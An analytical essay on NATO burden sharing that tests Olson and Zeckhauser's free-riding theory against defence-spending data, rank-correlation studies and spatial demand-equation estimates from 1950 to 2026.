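Olson and Zeckhauser noted the paradox that an alliance's forces may grow as its members become less friendly, because allies who suspect one another or have separate ambitions have more private reasons to arm. In the two-ally example, moving half the weight from total defence to own forces raises the total by about a fifth.

Olson and Zeckhauser admitted that suspicious allies coordinate badly and so get less out of each unit of force. But they ended their paper by asking how much smaller the small members' forces would be if those members had no private fears and quarrels. They suggested that the United States should perhaps not wish for too much unity, because it might be very expensive.

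The French nuclear force illustrates the paradox well. France built it out of distrust of Washington, but it also helps to deter an attack on France's neighbours. The paradox applies less well elsewhere because it assumes that forces bought for private reasons also serve the common purpose. A Portuguese battalion in Angola, for example, was not available to defend West Germany.

Greece and Turkey are a worse case. In the example, one ally's forces never harm the other, but a Greek warship bought with Turkey in mind makes Turkey less safe, and Turkey may buy one in reply. Both countries then spend more, and the alliance's statistics record a larger contribution to the common defence, although neither country is safer and the Soviet Union has little more to fear. Private benefits may therefore explain why small allies spend as much as they do without showing that the common defence is any less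 under-provided.

### Can the model be refuted?

A theory that allows for private benefits can easily become flexible enough to fit any spending figure. In the example, one can use what a very small ally spends to calculate the weight it must place on its own forces. Luxembourg's 1.7% in 1964 requires a weight of about 0.016, and Portugal's 7.7% requires about 0.075. The same calculation would work for any other small ally and any other percentage, so the perfect fit explains nothing.

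Published explanations can change in the same way. Oneal attributes Portugal's unusual spending to its colonies until 1975 and to its military governments after that. Both explanations may be true, but Oneal introduces a new private motive just when the old one no longer applies.

Private benefits can also explain why large countries spend so much. *Free-riding in alliances* points out that large countries have wider military interests than small ones, which raises their defence burdens whether or not anyone is free-riding. If large allies spend a higher percentage of their income on defence, the reason may be the exploitation that Olson and Zeckhauser predicted, or only that they have more private uses for their forces.

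The best protection against such after-the-fact explanations is to fix the measure of benefits before looking at the spending. Sandler and Forbes published their measure in 1980, so it was fixed in advance for later years. It averages each ally's shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders, meaning coastlines and land borders with non-members. The equal weights are arbitrary, but later researchers who kept to the formula could not adjust them to suit the results.

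Khanna and Sandler compared allies' defence burdens with their benefits at five-year intervals, and Sandler and Murdoch did so for every year of the 1990s. The two failed to match only in 1985, at the height of President Reagan's military build-up. Sandler and Murdoch attribute this to Reagan buying weapons whose benefits were more public. That is possible, but a large enough rise in American spending would have widened the gap whatever he bought.

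The test they used, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can also miss a lopsided split of the burden. It ranks the 15 allies by the size of the gap between their burden and their benefit, with 1 for the smallest. It then adds up the ranks separately for the allies that pay too much and those that pay too little, and rejects the hypothesis that burdens match benefits only if the smaller sum is 25 or less. Suppose the two allies with the largest gaps both pay too much and the other 13 all pay too little. The smaller sum is then 15 + 14 = 29, so the mismatch is not statistically significant. Yet this could be the pattern that the exploitation hypothesis describes, in which a few large allies bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

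Sandler and Murdoch also predicted in 2000 that peacekeeping, high-technology weapons and forces that could move quickly to distant crises would make NATO's benefits more public again. The large allies would then carry more of the burden, and the match between burdens and benefits would weaken. Sandler and Shimizu later found that the match broke down after 2002, even when their measures of benefits included the risk of terrorism. The first sign that rich allies were carrying the defence burden of poor ones came only in 2010.

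This is a qualified success for the model, because the prediction came without a date and the break may have had a different cause. The United States began spending a larger share of its GDP on defence in 2002, to fight a war on terror after an attack on its own territory. To the extent that this spending served American purposes, it bought a private benefit, and the mismatch is little evidence of free-riding. NATO's enlargement cannot have started the break, because the next seven members joined only in 2004.

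A more demanding test would be to follow an ally whose private reasons for arming change while the common danger stays the same. If Greece and Turkey settled their disputes and neither spent any less, that would count against the model. Relations between them improved after 1999, and Sandler and Shimizu report that Turkey's defence spending fell as a share of GDP over the following decade. But the share also fell in Belgium, Germany and Italy, which had no such dispute.

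Another possible test of the private-benefits explanation is what allies buy. A small country that arms for private reasons should prefer forces it can use by itself, such as infantry and patrol ships. If it spent most of its budget on specialised units that were useful only alongside American ones, private benefits would be a poor explanation. A researcher could have named the private purpose for Greece or Portugal before looking at the budget, but it is much harder to say in advance what private purpose would have led Denmark to spend 3.3% of its national income on defence in 1964 rather than 2% or 5%.

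## Do larger allies pay a larger share of income? The evidence from 1950 to 2017

Olson and Zeckhauser expected NATO members with larger economies to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, and they tested this in 1966. Their theory could be right about this pattern across the alliance even if it fails to explain why one country spends 3.3%.

### The 1966 test

Olson and Zeckhauser left out Iceland and ranked the other 14 NATO members twice, by gross national product (GNP) in 1964 and by defence spending as a percentage of GNP. If larger allies spend a larger share of their income on defence, the two rankings should be similar.

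| Ally | Rank by GNP | Defence as % of GNP | Rank by % | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 9.0 | 1 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Britain | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 0 |
| France | 4 | 6.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Italy | 5 | 4.1 | 10 | 25 |
| Canada | 6 | 4.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 4.9 | 7 | 0 |
| Belgium | 8 | 3.7 | 12 | 16 |
| Denmark | 9 | 3.3 | 13 | 16 |
| Turkey | 10 | 5.8 | 5 | 25 |
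| Norway | 11 | 3.9 | 11 | 0 |
| Greece | 12 | 4.2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portugal | 13 | 7.7 | 2 | 121 |
| Luxembourg | 14 | 1.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 232 |

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient turns the total into a number between 1 (the rankings are identical) and −1 (one is the reverse of the other). For n countries it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 232) ÷ (14 × 195) = 0.490

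Comparing the allies two at a time also shows the strength of the link. In 63 of the 91 possible pairs, the ally with the larger economy also spent the larger percentage, while in the other 28 it spent the smaller one. Kendall's coefficient, which some later researchers preferred, is the difference between those two counts divided by the number of pairs, or about 0.38.

If size and burden were unrelated, chance would produce a Spearman coefficient of 0.490 or more about 4% of the time. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level in a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the direction the theory predicts. Figures for 1960 from another source gave a stronger correlation of 0.635.

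NATO's larger members were often richer per head too, and their wealth might have made them spend more. When Olson and Zeckhauser held income per head constant, Kendall's coefficient rose slightly, to 0.445, so differences in wealth could not explain the pattern. They also conceded that a large country might spend a larger share of its income on defence than a small one even without an alliance, in which case a positive correlation need not come from free-riding.

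### How much depends on three countries

The coefficient is fragile, as recalculating it from the same table shows. The United States comes first in both rankings and Luxembourg comes last in both. Removing them leaves the sum of the squared rank differences at 232 but reduces the sample to 12 allies, so the correlation falls to 0.19. A sample of that size needs about 0.51 to be significant. Removing either one alone gives 0.36, which is not significant either. Adding Iceland, which was last in both rankings, would have raised the original figure to 0.59.

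Portugal has the opposite effect, because it alone accounts for more than half of the 232. Without Portugal, the correlation among the other 13 allies is 0.73. Without the United States, Luxembourg and Portugal, the correlation among the remaining 11 is 0.55, which is roughly at the threshold of significance.

Size and burden were apparently somewhat linked among the mid-sized allies as well, but only when Portugal is excluded. Portugal's war in Angola is a good reason to exclude it, but a researcher would be most likely to think of that reason after seeing the figures.

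### The United Nations and foreign aid

Olson and Zeckhauser looked for the same pattern in the United Nations. A committee of experts sets each member's contribution, or quota, by a formula, but in the early 1960s many members did not pay in full. If larger members value the organisation more, they should come closer to paying their full quota, or exceed it. Among 97 members in 1961, the correlation between GNP and the percentage of the quota paid was 0.404, significant at the 1% level.

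The United Nations result covers 97 countries, so it does not depend on two or three of them as the NATO result does. But large economies may have paid more reliably because they could afford to, and Olson and Zeckhauser did not report checking whether income per head explained the United Nations result.

The evidence on foreign aid was mixed. Aid is a public good among donors to the extent that they all want poor countries to develop, and the theory then predicts that larger donors give a larger percentage of their income. The correlation was 0.770 in one set of figures for 1960, significant at the 1% level, but 0.439 in another set covering 12 donors in 1962, which was not significant. The 1962 figures came from the economist John Pincus, who had discounted the value of loans at the donor's own interest rate, so a loan on near-commercial terms counted as little aid. Olson and Zeckhauser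 decided to wait for more research before accepting or rejecting the hypothesis. They suspected that private benefits were important, since many donors gave mainly to their past or present colonies.

### The link fades after 1966

Researchers have since repeated the NATO test for most years from 1950 to 2017. John Oneal and Mark Elrod asked how much of the variation in allies' burdens GDP could explain. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, extended the series to 2017. The samples are always small. NATO had 15 members until Spain joined in 1982, and researchers usually leave out Iceland because it spends almost nothing on defence.

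| Study | Years | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Ypersele de Strihou | 1955, 1963 | Regression of burden on the logarithm of GNP | Significant |
| Russett | 1950–67 | Kendall | Significant in every year sampled, but much weaker from 1961 |
| Oneal and Elrod | 1953–84, selected years | Share of variation explained by GDP | Significant up to 1968 only |
| Sandler and Forbes | 1960–75 | Kendall | Significant in 1960–66 and 1973 |
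| Khanna and Sandler | 1960–92 | Kendall | Often significant up to 1966, never afterwards |
| Sandler and Murdoch | 1988–99 | Spearman, 15 allies (18 in 1999) | 0.31 in 1988, 0.05 in 1996, 0.12 in 1999; never significant |
| Sandler and Shimizu | 1999–2010 | Spearman, 18 to 27 allies | −0.02 in 2009, 0.27 in 2010; never significant |
| Kim and Sandler | 2011–17 | Correlation of burden with GDP rank | "Clear evidence" of a positive link |

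The studies agree that the link weakened during the 1960s. The 1973 exception is doubtful, because Khanna and Sandler did not find it with the same kind of test. Sandler and Murdoch connect it with the Vietnam War, although the last American combat troops left Vietnam in March of that year.

Portugal may account for much of the early weakening. In 1960, the year before the fighting in Angola began, it spent about 4.5% of its national income on its military, and by 1964 it was spending 7.7% of GNP. Olson and Zeckhauser's correlation fell from 0.635 in 1960 to 0.490 in 1964. Without Portugal, the correlation is higher in 1964 than in 1960. The two years' figures come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the correlation had weakened among the other allies. Portugal can't explain everything, though, because the correlation did not recover after the country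 gave up Angola in 1975. By then the heavy Greek and Turkish budgets and the strategy of flexible response may have been keeping it weak.

After the Cold War the correlation almost disappeared. Sandler and Murdoch attributed this to large allies cutting their defence budgets more deeply than small ones. When the correlation then rose from 0.05 in 1996 to 0.12 in 1999, they wondered whether the return they had predicted had begun. That rise is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 15 to 18 countries, and three new members had joined in the meantime.

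They also used budgets from 1998 to predict how the correlation would change if particular countries joined the alliance. Adding the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovenia, Slovakia, Romania and the three Baltic states raised it from 0.08 to 0.37, because the Baltic states had tiny economies and spent little on defence. The calculation assumed that new members would not change their spending. All nine had joined by 2004, along with Bulgaria, but Sandler and Shimizu found a correlation of only 0.14 that year.

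The prediction failed because several of the new members were spending a larger share of GDP on defence than some of the large, established allies. In 2004 Bulgaria spent 2.6%, Romania 2.0%, Lithuania 1.8% and Estonia 1.7%, compared with 1.4% in Germany and 1.1% in Canada. This spending does not suggest that they meant to free-ride on their larger allies. Sandler and Shimizu think the new members were trying to integrate themselves into NATO's military structure.

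The correlation between allies' GDP and the share of it they spent on defence rose from −0.02 in 2009 to 0.27 in 2010. Over the same period, defence spending fell from 2.6% to 1.2% of GDP in Latvia, from 2.3% to 1.6% in Bulgaria and from 1.7% to 1.2% in Lithuania. Sandler and Shimizu took this as a hint of exploitation but wanted more years of data. The timing suggests a simpler cause, at least for 2010, since these countries were cutting public spending of every kind after the financial crisis.

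Kim and Sandler then found that the link held for 2011–17. They argue that Russian nationalism, terrorism and civil wars had made more of NATO's defence a public good. That would explain why the link outlasted the crisis. But the period includes both three years of austerity and the years after Russia annexed Crimea, when spending near the Russian border began to rise.

These studies do not all use the same standard for significance. The probabilities reported by Sandler and Murdoch, and by Sandler and Shimizu, correspond to a two-tailed test, which also counts equally strong results in the opposite direction and so doubles the probability of a chance finding. By that standard, Olson and Zeckhauser's correlation of 0.490 would have a probability of about 8% and would not be significant at the 5% level.

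The choice of test hardly matters for the 1990s, when the correlations were too low to pass either one, but it could change the date when the link returned. With income per head held constant, the correlations for 2004, 2005 and 2010 were between 0.36 and 0.39, and all three would pass a one-tailed test. They fall to between 0.12 and 0.22 when exposed borders are also held constant, so the evidence for an earlier return is not strong.

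### What a share of GDP leaves out

Sandler and Murdoch prefer to measure burdens as a percentage of GDP, rather than by spending or soldiers per person, because GDP reflects what each country can afford. But what a government spends, what its country gives up and what its allies get can all be quite different.

A government that pays double the going price for a tank spends a larger share of GDP on defence without making anyone safer. Conscription, by contrast, makes the burden look smaller than it is. Suppose a country with a GDP of $100 billion drafts 50,000 young men, each of whom could have earned $20,000 a year more in a civilian job. They lose $1 billion a year, or 1% of GDP, and none of it appears in the defence budget. In the 1964 table, Belgium, Norway, Italy, Greece and Canada all lie between 3.7% and 4.4%. All but Canada had conscription, so a correction of that size would have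 changed their order.

Some costs are left out of the defence budget for other reasons. Sandler and Hartley (1999), in *NATO burden sharing and related issues*, mention the cost of hosting American forces and Germany's large payment towards the Gulf War of 1991, which came from elsewhere in its public finances. Hosting is hard to count as a burden because the troops also helped protect the host country. European governments complained about the nuisance of having them, but at first opposed plans to withdraw them after the Cold War, since an attack on a country where American soldiers were stationed was likely to bring in the United States.

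Defence spending as a percentage of GDP also doesn't show which allies do the fighting. Denmark spent about 1.4% of its GDP on defence in 2009, less than a third of the American percentage, but it lost more than 40 soldiers in Afghanistan, roughly as many per head as the United States. Germany also sent troops to Afghanistan, but restricted what commanders could do with them. Sandler and Hartley rightly observe that each ally draws attention to whichever contribution makes it look best, but those contributions are still real.

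Several smaller allies give generously to the United Nations and to poor countries, so a broader measure might favour them. Sandler and Murdoch tested this by adding peacekeeping and foreign aid to defence spending. For 1994–97 the correlation with GDP rose slightly but stayed insignificant, mainly because defence budgets are much larger than the other two items. Sandler and Shimizu repeated the test and found a strong correlation of 0.54 in 2010. Rich donors such as Germany, Canada and Norway had moved up the ranking, while the poorer new members were cutting back.

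Judging whether a burden is disproportionate requires a standard of fairness as well as an accurate measure of spending. In 1964 the United States, with an income of $2,933 a head, could give up 9% of it more easily than Portugal could with $316. Van Ypersele de Strihou used the British tax system of the time, in which rates rose with income, as a standard of fairness. Olson and Zeckhauser report that, by this standard, the United States was paying about the right amount, the larger European members too much and the smallest too little.

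### Costs compared with benefits

The exploitation hypothesis is strictly about each ally's share of the costs and benefits, not the percentage of its income that it spends. In 1970 the United States paid just under 75% of NATO's military spending and received about 35% of the benefit, which Sandler and Forbes measured by averaging each ally's shares of GDP, population and exposed borders. Yet Khanna and Sandler found no significant mismatch between costs and benefits in the alliance that year.

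Both findings can be right, because the Wilcoxon test that Khanna and Sandler used ranks the gaps and ignores how large the largest one is. Sandler and Murdoch consider it an advantage that extreme values don't distort rank correlation either, but in NATO the extreme value is the United States, the country the argument is about.

While the link between size and burden was disappearing among the allies generally, the three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, went on overpaying by about as much as before. Sandler and Murdoch provide figures for nine years between 1965 and 1992, and in every one of them the three countries' combined share of the cost exceeded their estimated share of the benefit by between 31 and 39 percentage points. The gap was 36 points in 1965 and 35 in 1992.

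This result is only as reliable as the estimates of benefit, which are poor. They give Canada 26% of NATO's benefits in 1990, nearly as much as the United States with 30%, because its coastline is by far the longest in the alliance, though probably few people expected the Soviet army to land on most of it. When Sandler and Murdoch added openness to trade as a fourth kind of benefit, Luxembourg's share for 1991 rose from 0.05% to 4.8%, yet they still found no significant mismatch. They took this as a sign that their results were robust, but it may equally show that the test would miss almost any mismatch.

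Sandler and Shimizu used terrorist attacks on an ally's soil as their fourth component, reasoning that a country at risk gains most from efforts to reduce the risk. In 1999 Greece spent 4.3% of its GDP on defence, the highest percentage of the 18 allies they compared, but it paid only 1.3% of NATO's costs and supposedly received 7.7% of the benefits. When the allies are ranked by the ratio of costs to benefits instead of by share of GDP, Greece falls from first place to seventeenth, ahead of only Canada, and Belgium rises from fifteenth to fifth. Two years later, after fewer attacks, Greece's estimated benefit was down to 1.6%, although its share of the costs had not changed.

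By the same measure, the United States' share of NATO's spending rose from 55.5% in 1999 to 68.4% in 2010, while its estimated share of the benefits fell from 26% to 23%. Sandler and Shimizu advise discounting this somewhat, because much of the money served American interests outside NATO. Britain was the only other ally whose share of the costs exceeded its share of the benefits in 2010, at 5.7% and 5.4%. Germany, the alliance's second-largest economy, paid 4.7% of the costs and received 6.0% of the benefits.

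## Do allies cut back when others spend more?

Germany's share of NATO's benefits in 2010 was larger than its share of the costs, according to estimates, but it was not necessarily free-riding. Germans may have wanted a small army however much the United States spent. To detect free-riding, researchers have to track how a country's defence budget changes when its allies spend more or less.

### The demand equation

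Most researchers estimate some version of an equation that economists call a demand equation for defence:

ln(own spending) = a + b × ln(income) + c × ln(price) + d × ln(threat) + e × ln(allies' spending) + error

The error covers everything else that affects the budget. Because the variables are in logarithms, each coefficient from b to e is the percentage change in defence spending that goes with a 1% change in its variable. If b is 0.7, a country with 1% more income spends 0.7% more on defence.

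Nearly every theory predicts that b and d are positive, since richer and more threatened countries should spend more. The sign of c is uncertain, because a government that faces dearer tanks may buy fewer of them and still pay more in total. Many researchers leave the price out. The theories disagree about e, the response to allies' spending:

| Theory | Predicted e | e in the two-ally example |
|---|---|---|
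| Defence is a pure public good | Strongly negative | −2.6 (incomes of 100 and 95) |
| Defence also has private benefits | Mildly negative, or positive if allies' forces work better together | −0.17 (incomes of 100 and 50) |
| Defence is a superior good in the strict sense, or all its benefits are private | Zero | 0 |
| Allies bargain over their contributions | Positive, but usually below 1 | – |

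The last column gives figures for the smaller ally. The first row uses incomes of 100 and 95 because an ally with an income of 50 buys no defence in the original model and so has nothing to cut.

The pure public good theory also predicts how much a country should cut. It treats allies' defence spending, or spill-in, as extra income. If a country spends 2 cents of each extra dollar of income on defence, an extra dollar of allied spending should make it cut its own defence spending by 98 cents, leaving the total 2 cents higher.

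### Why e is hard to estimate

Allies react to one another's spending at the same time. Suppose Belgium raises its defence budget for domestic reasons and the Netherlands cuts its own in response. A researcher estimating how Belgium responds to Dutch spending will see high Belgian spending alongside low Dutch spending, and may mistake the Dutch reaction for a Belgian one.

Allies also react to the same enemy. If the Soviet Union builds up its forces, Norway might raise its budget by 4% if the Americans don't raise theirs, but by only 3% if they do. In the second case Norway is free-riding, yet the two budgets rise together, so e looks positive. This error and the Belgian one bias the estimate in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious whether a simple regression will put e too high or too low.

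Budgets also change slowly. Governments can't quickly cut soldiers' pay, pensions or payments for ships they ordered years ago. An ally that wants to spend less because America is spending more may need several years to do it.

One remedy for the first problem is an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a country's defence budget only by changing its allies' spending. In a study of Belgium, Dutch economic growth might serve, because it raises Dutch defence spending and, if Belgian income is held constant, gives Belgium little other reason to change its own. The researcher takes only the part of Dutch spending that Dutch growth predicts and checks how Belgium responds to it. Belgian income has to be held constant because the two economies tend to boom together, and the method fails if Dutch growth is linked to the Belgian budget in any other way.

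A spatial lag measures the spill-in as a weighted sum of the allies' budgets. Nearby allies usually get larger weights, because a Polish division is worth more to Lithuania than a Portuguese one. The weights don't solve the problem that allies react to each other's spending, so researchers combine the spatial lag with instruments or estimate all the allies' equations as one system. To account for budgets that change slowly, they can add the country's own spending in the previous year to the equation.

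### Responses to Washington and Moscow

Murdoch and Sandler made early attempts to measure e in the 1980s by estimating reaction functions, which became more positive under flexible response. In 1990 they modelled an ally's spending as a function of its income, allied spending and Soviet spending.

In two 1990 papers, Glenn Palmer divided the United States' allies into larger and smaller ones, and found that both groups raised their defence burdens when the American burden rose, though by less than one for one. The larger allies responded more. He thought allies were bargaining over their contributions year after year, which should produce this kind of partial matching. But if the United States and its allies were all reacting to the Soviet Union, their budgets would also have risen together without any bargain.

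Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer make that criticism of Palmer in *Free-riding in alliances*. Because levels of spending also reflect an ally's wider military interests, they studied how the yearly growth in 12 allies' military spending from 1956 to 1988 depended on growth in American spending. They added Soviet growth for the years when it was faster than American growth. To deal with mutual reactions, they assumed that no single ally could influence either superpower's budget, which is reasonable because even Britain never provided more than 7.4% of NATO's spending.

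The table gives their estimates of the change in an ally's spending growth, in percentage points, for each extra point of growth in a superpower's spending.

| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
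| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Plümper and Neumayer call an ally a free-rider if the sum is below 1. An ally can reach 1 by matching American growth, by matching Soviet growth when it is faster, or by some mixture of the two. Only Portugal does, and it would fall short if they counted only its years as a democracy. West Germany's sum rises to 1.34 if they leave out the Vietnam War years, so they consider its case undecided.

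This is a demanding definition. Neutral Sweden had no obligation to match American military growth either, and it might well have failed the same test despite having no ally to ride on. Free-riding in the strict sense concerns only the response to American growth. That response was significantly negative for four allies (Turkey, Belgium, the Netherlands and France) and significantly positive for two (Portugal and Canada), while the other six showed no clear response. West Germany's budget followed the Soviet budget closely and the American one hardly at all, which looks more like a response to danger than free-riding.

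The individual estimates are also unstable. Italy's response to American growth is 0.40 if the model omits the Vietnam War years, but −0.07 if it gives each country its own baseline and trend. Turkey's ranges from −0.92 to −0.30. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that many coefficients are not robust, and defend only the conclusion that the sums stay below 1 for every ally except Portugal and possibly West Germany.

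The paper's other result fits poorly with Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. If small allies free-ride most, the sum should rise with GDP, but the correlation between free-riding and GDP was close to zero with or without Portugal. Closeness to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, predicted the sums much better. Among the 11 allies other than Portugal, those that bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea tended to free-ride less, with a correlation of −0.72.

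### Responses to neighbouring allies

Later studies mostly use spatial lags. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, weighted each ally's spending by distance in one version and counted only bordering allies, plus the United States, in another. They used two-step GMM (the generalised method of moments), a form of instrumental variables that combines several instruments. They estimated that members spent less when their allies spent more in all three periods they examined (1968–2015, 1991–2015 and 1999–2015).

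They also extended the data back to 1950 and found that distance made no difference to spill-ins until after 1974. That fits the joint-product theory quite well, since location should matter more once an alliance depends on conventional forces. But the theory also implies that free-riding should have weakened after 1974, and George and Sandler found plenty of it.

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they published new estimates that again showed free-riding. In *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991-2020* (2024), Kim and Sandler added foreign aid and United Nations peacekeeping to military spending and still found that allies contributed less when others contributed more.

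George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, split defence budgets for 1991–2022 by type of spending. They found the most free-riding in equipment, then in operations and maintenance, and the least in personnel. One possible reason is that a soldier's wages benefit the home country whatever the allies do, while an extra fighter jet also helps defend the allies. Another is that a government under pressure can delay buying a jet more easily than it can dismiss a battalion.

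Worldwide studies often find the opposite sign. In data for 120 countries in 1991, Benjamin Goldsmith found that a country's defence burden was higher where its neighbours' burdens were higher. Two choices explain much of the disagreement:

- **Which countries are in the sample.** Neighbours around the world are often rivals, so a positive response may be an arms race. A NATO sample contains mostly friends, with Greece and Turkey as the obvious exception.
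- **How the researchers measure spending.** George and Sandler point out in *EU Demand for Defense, 1990–2019* (2021) that studies of spending as a share of GDP generally find a positive response, whereas their own studies of spending in money find a negative one. A recession can produce the positive result by itself. If GDP falls across Europe and defence budgets don't, every country's burden rises at once, though nobody has bought anything.

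Spending in money is a better measure than spending as a share of GDP for testing whether allies cut back when others spend more. The spill-in that protects an ally is its neighbours' military force, and a recession can raise a neighbour's spending as a share of GDP without adding any force.

### How large is the response?

A negative and statistically significant coefficient can still be tiny. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated the size of the effect for 27 allies up to 2021. They weighted allies by the distance between capitals and, unlike the earlier NATO studies, included each country's previous-year spending.

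The model for 1975–2021 predicts that an ally will spend 0.016% less in the same year if all the other allies spend 1% more. If the model leaves out the previous year's spending, the estimated cut is 0.046%, about three times as large. But a permanent 1% increase by the others lowers the ally's spending by 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years, depending on the estimation period.

The small effect grows because each year's budget starts from the last one. If 98% of any change carries over to the next year, a cut of 0.016% repeated every year adds up to about 0.21% after 15 years. If only 90% carries over, the total is about 0.13%. The long-run figure therefore depends heavily on how much carries over, and on the assumption that governments keep responding the same way for 15 years. The negative sign is more robust, since it remained when Kuokštytė and Kuokštis removed the United States from the sample,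 and when they added Russian military spending and its interaction with each ally's distance from Russia.

NATO's members spent about $1.4 trillion in 2025, so an extra $10 billion from the United States would raise the total by about 0.7%. The model predicts that a small ally with a $10 billion annual defence budget would respond by cutting a little over $1 million in the first year. After 15 years, its annual budget would be $15–22 million, or about 0.2%, lower than it would otherwise have been.

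The pure public good theory predicts a cut of almost $10 billion, which would abolish the country's armed forces.

If all the other allies responded in the same proportion, together they would eventually cut about $1 billion a year, a tenth of the American increase. That estimate may be too high, because it treats American money as if it were spread across the alliance. Washington is about 18 times as far from Copenhagen as Berlin is, so in the model a 1% rise in German spending affects Denmark about 18 times as much as a 1% rise in American spending. This weighting is odd, because the United States supplies most of the spill-in. In one check, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis gave the United States the same weight as each country's closest ally, and their main findings held.

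The long-run response of −0.21 to −0.31 is close to the −0.17 in the two-ally example with private benefits, and far from the −2.6 in the example without them. I didn't choose the weights in the first example to fit NATO, so the match is partly luck, but the two predictions are far enough apart for the comparison to be informative. Allies seem to free-ride a little over many years.

### Does joining an alliance lower spending?

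A country could ignore small changes in its allies' budgets and still spend far less than it would without an alliance. The demand equation can't show whether this happens, because a study of NATO members contains no information about how they would behave outside NATO. Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, since countries often join an alliance because they are in danger, and countries in danger spend more.

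*Free-Riding in Alliances? New Data Challenges a Key Diplomatic Theory* summarises a test of free-riding in 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. The political scientist Joshua Alley measured each member's size by its share of the alliance's GDP and found little support for the claim that small members free-ride.

In separate work on treaty design, Alley found that smaller powers tend to spend less after joining deep alliances and more after joining shallow ones. Deep alliances go beyond a promise to fight and provide for things like bases, joint planning or an integrated command. He argues that this cooperation makes the promise of help more believable, so a small member can safely rely on it. NATO is among the deepest alliances, so on this account its small members should be spending less than they would alone, even if they barely react to this year's American budget. *A Quantitative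 and Causal Analysis of NATO Allies' Defence Spending*, a Vilnius University research project, lists the question among those on which scholars still disagree.

### The case against the free-riding label

Some historians and political scientists think economists have misdescribed how allies behave. *Friendly Rivals* (2003), Wallace Thies's history of NATO bargaining, depicts governments that negotiated from the start over who should supply which forces, each trying to shift part of the work to the others. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, by contrast, each ally takes the others' spending as given and adjusts its own. If Thies is right, an ally's budget partly reflects the last deal it made, and budgets that rise together may show that a deal succeeded rather than that allies ignore one another's spending.

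Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that free-riding was not the allies' first resort during the Cold War. If the Europeans appear to be free-riding now, he thinks it is because they agreed with the United States not to acquire nuclear weapons. An ally that forgoes its own nuclear weapons at the United States' request and relies on American ones is keeping its side of that agreement. This is persuasive about nuclear weapons, although Britain and France built them anyway, but less so about conventional forces, because the agreement did not stop allies such as Belgium from buying more tanks.

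In 2011 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, warned that allies which had neglected their forces for years might be unable to rebuild them if the United States could no longer protect them. Lanoszka replies that NATO members in Central and Eastern Europe were already arming against Russia during the Ukrainian crisis that began in 2014.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, raises the simpler objection that an ally which sees no threat and spends little is not free-riding. That is correct, but it only slightly weakens the spatial studies. They compare each country with itself over time, so a country doesn't count as a free-rider just because it has always felt safe and spent little.

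The think tank also notes that many allies spent more in 2022 even though the American budget was already very large. This doesn't refute the estimates, because a response as small as the one Kuokštytė and Kuokštis found would be invisible in the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Economic growth can hide it too. In Plümper and Neumayer's estimates, one extra percentage point of GDP growth raised the growth of an ally's military spending by about 0.7 points, more than twice the long-run effect of a 1% spending increase by every other ally.

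## Danger and distance: NATO spending from 2014 to 2026

Olson and Zeckhauser made an exception for times of exceptional insecurity, when they thought allied help might no longer reduce a country's own effort. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are two chances to check this. Both times the danger to NATO's members grew, and the European allies and Canada then spent more. If the exception holds, none of them should have spent less because of what the others spent.

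### Two invasions, two responses

The dollar figures below are in 2021 prices and exchange rates, which removes inflation and currency swings.

| Year | European allies and Canada, $ billion | % of GDP | United States, $ billion | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 279 | 1.40 | 747 | 3.71 |
| 2018 | 322 | 1.48 | 724 | 3.25 |
| 2022 | 372 | 1.62 | 780 | 3.20 |
| 2023 | 402 | 1.71 | 788 | 3.15 |
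| 2024 | 480 | 1.97 | 850 | 3.30 |
| 2025 | 574 | 2.33 | 838 | 3.19 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 634 | 2.53 | 850 | 3.17 |

The figures up to 2025 come from NATO's annual report of March 2026, and the estimates for 2026 come from its July tables. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, summarises the July tables, which also lowered the European and Canadian total for 2025 slightly, to $571 billion.

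According to CSIS, the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33% between 2014 and 2022 and by 54% in the next three years. Part of the 54% reflects Finland and Sweden joining the alliance. Without them the rise is 48%, or about 14% a year, compared with less than 4% a year between 2014 and 2022, after Russia annexed Crimea.

American defence spending grew by 12% between 2014 and 2025, but the economy grew by 30%, so defence spending fell as a share of GDP. Most of the fall had happened by 2017, when European and Canadian spending was only 11% above its 2014 level, so it is hard to explain the fall as a response to higher spending by allies.

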